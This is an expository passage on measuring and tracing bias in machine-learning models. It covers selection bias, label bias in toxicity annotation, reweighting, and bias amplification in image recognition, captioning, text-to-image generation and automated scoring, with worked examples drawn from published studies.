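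Developers' tests of current models raise the same question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes system cards that describe how it tested each model. A 2026 card lists three tests under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the aim of the political test as equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis for opposing viewpoints. Under the definition, the attribute is the viewpoint and the ideal is equal treatment, so the test measures outcome disparity. Neither this test nor BBQ compares error rates between users of different ages, dialects or levels of education.

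Another part of the cards comes closer to doing so. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often the model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, which correspond to the misses and false flags of a toxicity filter. The prompts are in seven languages, and language is an attribute of the user, but the main tables pool the languages into a single rate. Without special instructions, the model refused 0% of the harmless requests, so there was no disparity between languages in those refusals. It gave a harmful response to 5.3% of the harmful requests, but the rate could be much higher in Hindi or Korean. Reporting a separate rate for each language would measure error disparity with the same data. To do the same for age or dialect, a developer would need prompts written by people of different ages and dialects.

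## Tracing the mismatch to unrepresentative people or wrong labels

After measuring a disparity, an evaluator still has to find its cause. Two possible causes in the training data are unrepresentative writers and wrong labels. Shah and colleagues express the first, selection bias, as Q(Aₛ) ≁ P(Aₜ), and the second, label bias, as Q(Yₛ | Aₛ) ≁ P(Yₛ | Aₛ).

The formula for selection bias contains no labels. If 80% of the people behind the training texts are under 35, but only 40% of the target population are, the sample has a selection bias for age, however carefully the annotators worked. The formula for label bias takes each group separately, so the group's size makes no difference. If annotators marked 18% of a group's comments as toxic and the ideal is 10%, there is label bias whether the group wrote a tenth of the comments or half of them. Either fault can therefore occur without the other:

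| | Labels wrong | Labels right |
|---|---|---|
| Sample not representative | selection bias and label bias | selection bias |
| Sample representative | label bias | neither |

### Why the predictions don't identify the cause

The toxicity classifier flags 18% of the second group's comments, when the ideal is 10%. It could flag exactly the same comments whether its training set contained too few comments by that group or its annotators didn't know the group's dialect.

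A test on held-out texts can fail to reveal wrong labels, because the same annotators usually labelled both the training and test texts. If they misread a dialect, the model's mistakes match theirs, and its error rate looks low.

Three checks can help to separate the causes:

| Check | If the sample is at fault | If the labels are at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the writers' attributes with those of the target population | they differ | they may match |
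| Have people who know the group relabel a sample of its texts | few labels change | many labels change, mostly in one direction |
| Retrain with more of the group's texts, labelled by the same annotators | the disparity shrinks | the disparity remains or grows |

A mismatch may come from both unrepresentative people and wrong labels, and it may have other causes. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, a 2020 paper on removing signs of dialect from classifiers, points out that a model may learn a false link between African American English and abuse even when the annotations are perfect. Finding that relabelling leaves most labels unchanged therefore doesn't show that the sample is at fault.

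### Comparing the sample with the target population

Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, apply the definition of selection bias directly. They wanted to predict health statistics for American counties from what residents wrote on Twitter, using a sample of 6.06 million users in 2,041 counties. They used the users' language to estimate their ages and incomes, then compared the estimates with the census. They also had national figures on Twitter users from Pew surveys.

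| | Census | Sample, estimated from language | Twitter users, Pew surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 39.3 | 22.1 | 28.8 |
| Women | 50.4% | 53.8% | 48.3% |
| Median income | $48,280 | $36,437 | $58,660 |
| Bachelor's degree | 22.3% | 40.5% | 42.9% |

In both the surveys and the estimates, Twitter users were younger and better educated than the population. Their incomes were above the census figure in the surveys but below it in the estimates. The income estimates correlated poorly with the incomes people reported (0.41, compared with 0.86 for age). An evaluator who had only these estimates could easily have corrected for income in the wrong direction.

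A demographic difference also doesn't show how much worse a model will do. Rutowski, Shriberg and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models*, using a model that detects depression from transcripts of speech. They trained it on people aged 18 to 65, with a mean age of 30, and tested it on new speakers from the same population and on 161 people from a retirement community. They took the labels from a standard questionnaire and measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen session with depression higher than one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

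The AUC was 0.828 for the younger population and 0.761 for the retirement community. Rutowski and colleagues, who work for the company that developed the model, call this excellent portability. The drop was larger for people over 65, for whom the AUC was 0.688. The retirement community's overall AUC was higher because many of its sessions were with people aged 46 to 65, for whom it was 0.782.

They also found that the model did much better on older people whose questionnaires always put them in the same category (0.82) than on those who moved between "depressed" and "not depressed" (0.61). They compare the 0.82 with the result for the younger population and suggest that the effect of age nearly disappears. That comparison is unfair to the younger group, because each younger person in the test set took part only once, so nobody could remove the ones whose answers would have changed. But the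 finding suggests that uncertain labels explain part of the low scores. The older people's sessions were also shorter, and the speech recognition software may have made more mistakes on their voices. The study is consistent with selection bias, but to establish it, somebody would have to add older speakers to the training data and see whether the gap closed.

### Changing the mix of the training data

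Garimella, Banea and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of experiment for gender in *Women's Syntactic Resilience and Men's Grammatical Luck*. They identified who wrote 886 *Wall Street Journal* articles and trained taggers and parsers on sentences by women, by men, or by both in equal numbers. A parser works out the grammatical relations between the words in a sentence. Men had written nearly three times as many sentences, so the researchers discarded most of the men's to make the training sets the same size.

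The taggers and parsers did best on men's sentences when trained on men's sentences alone. They did best on women's sentences when trained on the mixture, and the differences were smaller. Garimella and colleagues concluded that women's writing was more varied and that men had "lucked out", because the usual training data are mostly men's writing. Shah and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a less biased sample improves performance.

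*Is there Gender Bias in Dependency Parsing?* (Go and Falenska, 2024) repeated the parsing experiments and found a different pattern. The figures are the percentage of words that the parser attached to the right word with the right relation.

| Study | Test sentences by | Trained on women | Trained on men | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garimella and colleagues | women | 83.17 | 83.12 | 83.46 |
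| Garimella and colleagues | men | 81.15 | 83.21 | 82.53 |
| Go and Falenska | women | 85.24 | 84.58 | 85.11 |
| Go and Falenska | men | 83.03 | 83.70 | 83.73 |

They traced the problem to how the original study had discarded sentences. Men's sentences were on average 0.24 words shorter than women's before that step and 3.19 words longer after it. Long sentences are harder to parse, so the step made the men's test sentences harder. By Garimella and colleagues' own counts, it also gave the parser trained on men's sentences about 15% more words to learn from.

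Go and Falenska had to rebuild the parser because the original software was obsolete, and they did not repeat the tagging experiments. Their English results still show a hint of selection bias. On each gender's sentences, the parser trained on that gender scored about 0.7 points higher than the parser trained on the other. But sentence length could also explain this, because they had kept the faulty procedure to reproduce the study. There is currently little reason to believe that the gender mix of the *Journal*'s authors has much effect on a parser.

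The evidence for age and dialect is better. Hovy and Søgaard measured an age gap, and *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) cites a finding that taggers trained on standard American English have unequal accuracy on tweets in African American English and other tweets. It also reports disparities for two parsers. These studies compare how finished tools perform on different groups, so they can't isolate the effect of the training data, as Garimella and colleagues tried to do. A repeat of that attempt should hold the length and topic of the texts constant, as well as their number.

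### Reweighting and what it corrects

If the sample has the wrong mix of people, the evaluator can give each person a weight, equal to the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 5% of texts by people under 35 and 15% of texts by everyone else:

| | Under 35 | 35 and over | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 15% | |
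| Share of the sample | 80% | 20% | 7% |
| Share of the target population | 40% | 60% | 11% |
| Weight | 0.5 | 3 | |

Without weights, the estimated error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15%, or 7%. With weights, it is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15%, or 11%. The second figure is the right one for the people who will use the system. But weighting corrects only this average and doesn't change the classifier, which still makes three times as many errors per text for older people.

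Developers can also apply the weights during training. A mistake on an older writer's text then counts six times as much as a mistake on a younger writer's, so the model may improve for older people, perhaps at the expense of younger ones. But weights add no information, so if the sample contains 200 texts by older people, the model still has only those 200 to learn from, and any peculiarities in them count three times as much as before.

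Survey researchers usually call this kind of adjustment post-stratification, because they sort people into groups, or strata, after collecting the data. Hovy and Prabhumoye use the word instead for removing texts by over-represented groups until the mix is right. With 800 texts by younger people and 200 by older ones, a developer who removes texts until 40% are by younger people keeps only 133 of the 800. Both methods produce the right shares, but removal discards two thirds of the data. In a paper on bias, "post-stratification" may mean either method.

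Giorgi and colleagues found that reweighting can also make predictions worse. For each county, they averaged users' word frequencies, weighting the users to resemble the county's population. From these averages, they predicted life satisfaction, the share of people in poor or fair health, and deaths from heart disease and suicide. The true figures came from surveys and official records, so the labels represented the population and only the texts had a selection bias. The scores are correlations between predicted and true figures, averaged over the four outcomes.

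| Correction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.640 |
| Age | 0.487 |
| Gender | 0.641 |
| Income | 0.599 |
| Education | 0.648 |
| All four, by a standard method | 0.541 |
| Income, with adapted methods | 0.677 |

Giorgi and colleagues give two reasons why the standard methods failed. The programs that estimated age and income pulled their estimates towards the average of their training data, which distorted the sample's apparent make-up. Some counties also had as few as 100 users, so certain groups had very few members, who received very large weights. If a group makes up 10% of a county's population but only one of the county's 100 users belongs to it, that user gets a weight of 10.

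Giorgi and colleagues adapted the method to deal with both problems. They shifted the estimates to match the national distribution in Pew's surveys, merged neighbouring groups until each had enough users, and smoothed the weights by adding imaginary users with the same mix as the population. Adding ten imaginary users to the county in the example would reduce the weight from 10 to 5.5. These changes raised the average correlation to 0.677. Most of the gain came from life satisfaction, where the correlation rose from 0.445 to 0.542. They appear to have chosen the settings using the same scores they report, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated.

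Correcting for age brought a slight gain at best, although the sample was far too young to be representative. The size of a demographic mismatch therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a correction will help. The scores measure accuracy across counties, so a higher score doesn't mean that predictions became more equal between groups of people.

### Labels that depend on what annotators know

The best-known evidence of label bias comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). They studied two widely used collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that crowdworkers had labelled for hate speech and other abuse, and used a program to estimate whether each tweet was in African American English. The estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

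Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The results for the smaller one show how misleading an overall error rate can be:

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Share of tweets without the label "offensive" that the classifier called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |

The classifier is more accurate for speakers of African American English than for other speakers, even though it wrongly flags nearly half of the dialect's tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive. Its accuracy can be this high only if there are very few such tweets. The two figures imply that annotators had labelled at least 87% of the dialect's test tweets offensive.

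Annotators misreading the dialect can't fully explain such a high share. Researchers built the collection by searching Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, so it contains few ordinary tweets by anyone. The dialect's speakers also use some of those terms among themselves without offence, which would bring more of their harmless tweets into the collection. The formula for selection bias would not reveal this problem, because a keyword search can yield the right number of speakers but an unrepresentative sample of their tweets. The formula for label bias would show a mismatch even if every label were correct, unless the evaluator set a separate ideal for tweets that contain such terms. To tell harsh annotators from a skewed search, an evaluator has to check individual labels.

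Harsh labeling alone doesn't explain the false flags, because Sap and colleagues counted them against the annotators' own labels. The classifier flagged many tweets that even these annotators had not called offensive, which points to a further cause. If the annotators were too harsh, the true rate of false flags is even higher.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets that had not been labelled for abuse. The classifier trained on the smaller collection gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned English. For users who had stated their race in a survey, the figures were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. Calling this difference a bias requires an ideal to compare it with, and Sap and colleagues assume in a footnote that the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in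 one dialect than in another. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a disparity in the same direction with classifiers trained on each of five collections. The disparity is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one dataset, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the annotators from that of the search terms.

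An experiment by Sap and colleagues does isolate the annotators. They took 1,351 tweets from the two collections and asked new crowdworkers whether each one could offend anyone and whether it offended them personally. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also saw its likely dialect, with instructions to think of dialect as a clue to the author's race, and others received a prompt to consider the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

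| What the workers considered | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Every reduction was statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so the change in labels came from what the annotators knew about the author, not from the choice of tweets.

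The experiment doesn't establish which labels are right. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of the workers were white. Asking speakers of the dialect to judge the tweets would have given a better standard. Sap and colleagues also did not train a classifier on the new labels, so it is unclear how much these labels would have reduced the disparity in predictions.

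Still, giving annotators the context that readers would have is an easy remedy. Reweighting the authors does not help, because it changes how much each group counts but not the share of toxic labels within each group, and label bias concerns only that share. Shah and colleagues list post-stratification as a remedy for label bias, but this makes sense only if the developer reweights the annotators.

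### Texts without a single right label

A text can also have more than one valid label. Hovy and Prabhumoye give the example of "social media", where one annotator may label "social" as an adjective and another may treat the whole phrase as a compound of two nouns. The choice depends on how far the annotator thinks the phrase has become a fixed term. Hovy and Prabhumoye credit Plank and others (2014) with showing that such disagreement is systematic, which means that adding annotators will not remove it.

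Toxicity is even harder to label. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) calls judging it an inherently subjective task and relates people's ratings to their identities and beliefs. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the results, annotators who scored high for racist beliefs were more lenient than others towards anti-Black language, but more likely to rate African American English as toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* also tested Perspective, a popular toxicity detector. For anti-Black language, its output was closer to the ratings of the annotators who scored high for racist beliefs. Giving each text a single label can therefore present one group's view as fact.

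Taking a majority vote hides disagreement among annotators and can create a disparity. Suppose 40% of annotators would call any given comment by group A toxic, and 60% would call any given comment by group B toxic. With enough annotators, a majority vote labels none of group A's comments toxic and all of group B's, so a 20-percentage-point difference in opinion becomes a 100-point difference in the labels.

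Statistical models of annotation can give careless annotators less weight, but Hovy and Prabhumoye warn that these models assume each text has one correct label. If only two of 20 annotators know a dialect, their labels will often differ from the others', and such a model could mistake those two for careless annotators.

An alternative is to make the ideal for each text a distribution of labels. The evaluator then has to decide whose opinions it should describe. Suppose 20% of a dialect's speakers and 50% of other people find a certain comment offensive:

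| People whose opinions count | Ideal share of "offensive" labels |
|---|---|
| A public in which 10% speak the dialect | 47% |
| A site where half the users speak it | 35% |
| The dialect's speakers only | 20% |

The public's opinion is a sensible ideal for a tool that predicts how audiences will react to a broadcast. For a filter on posts that the dialect's speakers write to each other, those speakers' opinion is better. Hovy and Prabhumoye also allow for replacing opinion with a clear rule that fixes the labels in advance. If a site bans certain threats, for example, the annotators only have to apply the ban, and their disagreements are more likely to be mistakes.

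The objection is less of a problem for the formula for label bias than for the two-by-two table. The formula compares distributions, so it can accommodate an ideal of 35%, whereas the table only allows labels to be right or wrong. Error disparity also changes, because Y is now a share. If 35% of the relevant people find a comment offensive, a model that predicts 0.35 has no error, while one that can only predict 0 or 1 is off by at least 0.35. Hovy and Prabhumoye also describe training methods that use disagreement, by adjusting the model less when it confuses categories that people often confuse. But a filter still has to remove the comment or leave it up, and the distribution doesn't determine what share of people must be offended to justify removing it.

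### Balanced shares and hidden faults

Developers often correct a dataset by balancing it, for example with equal numbers of examples for each label. A 2015 competition shows what this can miss. The task was to distinguish Twitter users who had publicly reported a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from those who had reported one of depression. Early systems did surprisingly well, given that clinicians find the two conditions hard to tell apart.

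Shah and colleagues explain that the systems had mostly learned to recognise age and gender. They describe the data as split evenly between the two conditions, but the training set in *Mental Illness Detection at the World Well-Being Project* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Sap and colleagues, 2015) was only roughly even, with 327 users with depression and 246 with PTSD. Their average ages were 21.7 and 27.9 respectively. Using eight facts about each account, including estimated age and gender, the system told the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.791. Adding everything the users had written raised it only to 0.810. The users' words helped much more in telling people with depression from people without either condition, where the same eight facts gave 0.685 and the full system 0.904. A companion paper, *The Role of Personality, Age and Gender in Tweeting about Mental Illnesses* (2015), also found that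 estimates of personality and demographics did surprisingly well by themselves.

Even when a dataset has equal numbers of each label, a model can score well by learning age. Suppose a dataset has 100 people with depression, 80 of them under 25, and 100 people with PTSD, 30 of them under 25. A model that predicts depression for everyone under 25 and PTSD for everyone else classifies 150 of the 200 people correctly, or 75%, without using any sign of illness. In a clinic for retired people where depression is twice as common as PTSD, the same model would diagnose everyone with PTSD and be wrong about two thirds of them.

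Balancing the labels did not remove the age difference, and anyone who checked only the number of people with each diagnosis would have missed it. To remove it, the developer has to match ages within each diagnosis. Shah and colleagues report that the organisers of the 2015 task added controls matched for age and gender. In the training set that Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues describe, the 572 people without either condition had an average age of 24.4, the same as the two patient groups combined. This allows a fair comparison between patients and other people, but the two patient groups still differed in average age by six years.

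Balancing an attribute can also cause problems. Suppose a collection has 900 reviews by younger people, 50% of them positive, and 100 by older people, 80% of them positive. Overall, 53% are positive. If the developer reweights the reviews so that each age group counts equally, the positive share rises to 65%, and age becomes more useful to the model as a clue to the label.

Correct shares also don't guarantee correct labels. Suppose 100 of a group's 1,000 comments are toxic. Annotators mark 100 comments as toxic, but 50 of those are harmless, and they miss 50 toxic ones. The labels have the ideal distribution, so label bias is zero under the formula, although 100 labels are wrong. Only relabelling individual comments would reveal the errors.

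Finally, a representative sample can contain too few examples from a small group for a model to learn from. If a group makes up 2% of the target population, a perfectly representative set of 10,000 comments contains 200 by that group. If one in ten of those is toxic, the model has only 20 examples of toxic comments by the group. The obvious remedy is to collect enough extra comments from the group to make its share of the training set larger than its share of the population. By the formula, this gives the training set a selection bias, but the developer should accept that bias if it reduces the disparity in the predictions. The evaluator can still use weights to restore the group to 2% when estimating the overall error.

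## When the model exaggerates a difference in its data

Overamplification arises in the fitting of the model, so it needs neither unrepresentative writers nor wrong labels. The full definition by Shah and colleagues involves three distributions:

Q(Ŷₛ | Aₛ) ≁ Q(Yₛ | Aₛ) ∼ P(Yₜ | Aₜ)

The last part adds that the training labels match the ideal, so predictions that depart from the labels also depart from the ideal. This can happen without anyone involved being prejudiced, because a model that has to give an answer on weak evidence predicts whatever was more common in training.

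The symbol ≁ doesn't indicate direction, so a model that shrinks a difference between groups satisfies the formula as well as one that exaggerates it. The word "overamplification" fits only the model that exaggerates the difference. An evaluator needs a signed measure to tell the two apart.

### How a 60% share becomes 100%

Suppose 60% of the captions for kitchen pictures mention a woman, 40% mention a man, and all of them are correct. A model has to caption new kitchen pictures in which the person is too blurred to make out. It must write "woman" or "man", and the kitchen is its only clue.

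| Rule for choosing the word | Captions with "woman" | Errors on women | Errors on men | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier word | 100% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Each word in proportion to its share | 60% | 40% | 60% | 48% |

The second rule keeps the distribution but makes more mistakes, because its guesses are unrelated to who is in the picture. Its error rate is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the more likely word has a share p, the first rule is wrong in 1 − p of cases and the second in 2p(1 − p). The difference is largest at p = 75%, where the error rates are 25% and 37.5%. Developers usually choose the first rule because it is more accurate. The model may have learned the correct probability of 0.6, in which case the exaggeration arises only when the software turns that probability into a single word.

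Most pictures do show the person. If half of all the pictures are clear and the model captions those correctly, always choosing the likelier word for the rest gives 80% women overall and an error rate of 20%. If all of them are clear, the share is 60% and there are no errors. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) point out in *Directional Bias Amplification* that a perfectly accurate model does not amplify bias. Accuracy conflicts with matching the distribution only when a picture doesn't show which word is correct.

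A caption writer can often avoid specifying gender. Wang and Russakovsky suggest writing "person", so that the caption can't get the gender wrong. Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (*Women also Snowboard*, 2018) instead want captioning models to base words like "man" and "woman" on the visible person, not on the room or nearby objects.

### The evidence from cooking and keyboards

Zhao, Wang and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this effect in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), using two image datasets. The first was imSitu, which Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi introduced in *Situation Recognition* (2016). Its labels give the activity in each picture and who or what fills each role, such as the agent who is cooking. Zhao and colleagues kept 212 activities that people perform, with about 60,000 images. The second was MS-COCO, an object recognition dataset, from which they took 66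 kinds of object and inferred people's gender from the captions. Their models scored combinations of labels together, so "cooking" could make "woman" more likely, and vice versa.

For each activity or object, they took the gender that made up more than half of the people in the training data. They subtracted its share in the training data from its share in the predictions for new images, then averaged the results. On the development data, which they kept out of training, the mean amplification was 5.0 percentage points for imSitu and 3.6 for MS-COCO. Some activities changed much more:

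| Activity | Men's share of agents, training | Men's share of agents, predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 33% | 16% |
| Serving | 40.2% | 12.2% |
| Tuning | 87.8% | 100% |

Amplification appeared for 46% of the activities and 66% of the objects. It was stronger where the training data were already lopsided, averaging 7.2 points for activities in which one gender had at least a 70% share. Partial evidence probably explains this pattern. A faint visual sign that the cook is a man may overcome a 55% expectation of a woman, but not an 85% one. The blurred-kitchen example can't explain it, since a 90% share has less room to grow than a 60% share.

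Shah and colleagues illustrate overamplification with different numbers. They write that 58% of imSitu captions with a person in a kitchen mention women, and that models trained on such data predict women 63% of the time. They credit the first figure to Yatskar and colleagues and the second to Zhao and colleagues. But Zhao and colleagues report neither figure and give no result for kitchens as a place. imSitu also consists of labelled activities and roles, not captions. Zhao and colleagues' headline result is that cooking is "over 33% more likely to involve females than males" in the training set, and that the model raises this to 68%. Both figures are percentage-point gaps between the two genders' shares.

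| | Women's share | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchens, as Shah and colleagues report | 58% to 63% | 16 to 26 points |
| Cooking, as Zhao and colleagues report | 67% to 84% | about 34 to 68 points |

Taken literally, "33% more likely" would mean four women for every three men, but the training set had two women for every man. The cooking figures are a good example when stated as shares.

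### Forcing the predictions back to the training shares

Zhao and colleagues adjusted the trained model's predictions without retraining it. They required the predicted gender ratio for each activity across the test set to stay within 5 percentage points of the training ratio. Their algorithm first makes the usual predictions. If a ratio is outside this limit, the algorithm penalises the overused combination, such as a woman cooking, and predicts everything again, for up to 100 rounds. In this example, the first predictions to change are those for the images with the weakest evidence for "woman".

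| Test data | Mean amplification | Activities or objects outside the limit | Recognition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu | 4.2 to 2.5 points | 149 to 102 | 24.14% to 24.01% |
| MS-COCO | 4.0 to 2.1 points | 38 to 16 | 45.40% to 45.38% |

The loss in accuracy was negligible, but the remedy only partly worked. In the cooking example, men's share rose from 16% to 20%, still far below the 33% in the training data. The method also needs a large batch of images at once, so it doesn't suit applications that must caption each picture as it arrives. And it assumes that the new images have the same true ratios as the old ones.

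Wang and Russakovsky found a simpler correction that did better on MS-COCO. The model was predicting "man" for 75.6% of the images, although only 71.2% showed men. They moved the threshold for "man" until the overall share was right, and Zhao and colleagues' measure fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. Most of the measured amplification had therefore come from a general tendency to predict "man", which had little to do with particular objects. This correction wouldn't help with the blurred kitchens, because every picture gets the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

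Both remedies aim only to match the training data, and the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that removing amplification reduces bias only to the level already in that data. If half the cooks should ideally be men, a model with no amplification still falls 17 percentage points short.

### Which label influences which

The drop to 0.1 points needs some caution, because Wang and Russakovsky also showed that the measure can get the direction of a bias wrong. Men appear in 56% of the MS-COCO pictures with ovens, and because that is more than half, the measure treats ovens as associated with men. But the collection has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men are under-represented near ovens. The trained model reduced their share by another 10 points, exaggerating the link between women and ovens. The measure records this as a negative amplification, which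 can cancel out a positive one elsewhere in the average.

Their own measure first checks whether a group and an object occur together more often than their overall frequencies would lead one to expect. It then separates two kinds of amplification, where T is the task, meaning the object or activity that the model has to recognise:

- Attribute to task: P(T̂ | A) − P(T | A). The person's gender affects which object the model reports.
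- Task to attribute: P(Â | T) − P(A | T). The object affects which gender the model reports.

They reverse the sign for pairs that occur together less often than expected, so a positive number always means exaggeration. Keyboards show why the separation matters.

| What one counts in MS-COCO | True | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Men's share of the pictures labelled "keyboard" | 70% | 83% |
| "Keyboard" among pictures that really show men | 0.32% | 0.20% |
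| "Man" among pictures that really show keyboards | 70% | 78% |

The top row is Zhao and colleagues' comparison, where the model supplies both labels in the predicted column. It shows an exaggeration but not its source. The other rows show that the model predicts keyboards too rarely in images of men and predicts men too often in images with keyboards, so the developer should work on the part that predicts gender.

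The formula for overamplification compares predictions with labels for a given attribute, so its direction is from attribute to task. Shah and colleagues' kitchen example runs from task to attribute, because the model predicts gender from a kitchen scene. An evaluator who uses only the formula could miss the case meant to illustrate overamplification.

Wang and Russakovsky tested the distinction by covering the people in the images. Covering more of each person gives a model less chance to use gender when predicting the object, and more reason to use the object when predicting gender. When they covered people completely, attribute-to-task amplification fell from 0.1 points to −0.5, and task-to-attribute amplification rose from 2.7 points to 4.9, averaged over five training runs. They recommend reporting confidence intervals, since two runs that differ only in their random starting point can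 have the same accuracy but different amplification. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they checked, 25 reported none.

Amplification is harder to measure in captions because gender can affect every word. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* proposed a measure called LIC. The evaluator hides the gender words in captions written by people and by the model under test, so "a woman is cooking" becomes "a ___ is cooking", and has another model guess the gender from the remaining words. If the guesses are more accurate for the tested model's captions, that model has tied its other words to gender more closely than people do. Nair, Tokas and Kerner, in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, object that LIC cannot identify the source of the amplification, which matters for choosing a remedy. Wang and Russakovsky found, for example, that the captioning model from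 *Women also Snowboard* got more gender words right in some pictures but then made new mistakes about objects based on the person's gender.

All these measures compare a model with its training data, but for some systems the right standard of comparison is unclear. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in pronouns for people in various occupations. Task-to-attribute amplification was 13.7 points when they compared the results with equal use of "he" and "she", 3.7 points with English Wikipedia, and −12.5 points with American labour statistics. Only Wikipedia was part of the training data, so only that comparison concerns overamplification. The other two measure outcome disparity under different ideals. COMPAS, the program for estimating defendants' risk of reoffending, had almost no amplification at nearly all thresholds, despite its large gap in false positives.

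### When prompts and captions differ

Training makes an image generator fit its data as closely as possible, so it is puzzling that the generator should end up with a different distribution. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) investigated this in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, using Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older generator whose training images and captions were public. For each of 62 occupations, they used four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images per prompt. A classifier labelled the gender of the people in these images and in training images whose captions named the same occupations.

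Their measure compares how far each set is from an even split:

Amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women among the generated images and T the percentage among the training images. If women appear in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, the distance from 50% grows from 25 points to 40, so amplification is 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

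Much of this exaggeration came from comparing prompts with captions that were worded differently. About 60% of the training captions stated a gender, but none of the prompts did. People also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. A prompt that says only "mechanic" therefore resembles the captions without gender words, whose images show women less often. Women made up 10% of the engineers whose captions gave no gender, the same share that the model generated.

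| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
| Any caption, with the captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because many captions specify which gender to draw. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. With similar captions and no gender words, the remaining amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues count only changes in the same direction, so they left out occupations in which the majority gender changed between training and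 generation. A change as large as 55% women to 10% would therefore not enter the average.

In Shah and colleagues' formula, the predictions and the labels both have the subscript s, for the source population. If the source consists of detailed captions, the formula already rules out using predictions for short prompts. But people do write short prompts when they use an image generator, and only 10% of the engineers it then shows them are women. The finding changes the explanation for this disparity but doesn't reduce it. It also points to a different remedy. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the training captions to resemble what users type.

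### Two meanings of amplification in 2026

Automated scoring of school tests is a case in which the predicted label has direct consequences for the writer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, studied short answers to five questions from the California Science Test, which human raters had scored 0, 1 or 2. Their attribute was whether the student was still learning English. They measured the gap between the groups in the share of answers with the top score:

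BiasAmp = (gap in the model's scores) − (gap in the human scores)

To imitate a small test, they trained a scoring model on only about 1,400 answers per question. Top-scoring answers from English learners made up less than 1% of the total. Because training minimises the average error, so few answers hardly influence what the model learns, and it may come to treat the phrasing of fluent speakers as a sign of knowledge. The model widened the existing gap on all five questions by 0.73 to 1.56 percentage points, or 3% to 9% of its original size.

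Their remedy, BRIDGE, uses a language model to rewrite top-scoring answers by fluent speakers in the style of English learners. A second model discards rewrites that don't resemble real students' answers. For each question, they added 20 of the remaining rewrites to the training data and compared the result with adding 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners.

| Question | BiasAmp, no additions | With 20 real answers | With 20 BRIDGE answers |
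|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 points | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 0.50 |

Accuracy changed by at most 0.21 points. The results for questions 1 and 5 are encouraging, but those for question 4 got slightly worse, and many of the improvements were about as large as the variation in scores between training runs. The method also assumes that what a student knows can be separated from how the student writes, which is more plausible in science than in an essay.

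Wang and colleagues take the −0.14 for question 1 to mean that the model no longer underrates strong English learners. The measure can't establish this because, like any comparison of shares, it misses errors that cancel out. The model could still underrate some strong English learners and overrate as many weaker ones without changing the result.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) uses "amplification" in a different sense. Soetan took 98 sentences from the American hospital notes on which a language model was trained, hid a word such as "requested" or "agitated" in each, and varied the patient's race and gender. Soetan then compared other patients with white patients on both the probability the model gave the hidden word and the word's frequency in the notes, and counted a finding as amplification if the two differences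 had opposite signs. For example, "requested" appears 8.46 times per 10,000 words in notes on Black patients and 4.49 times in notes on white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black patients.

Some invented differences show how far apart the two meanings are:

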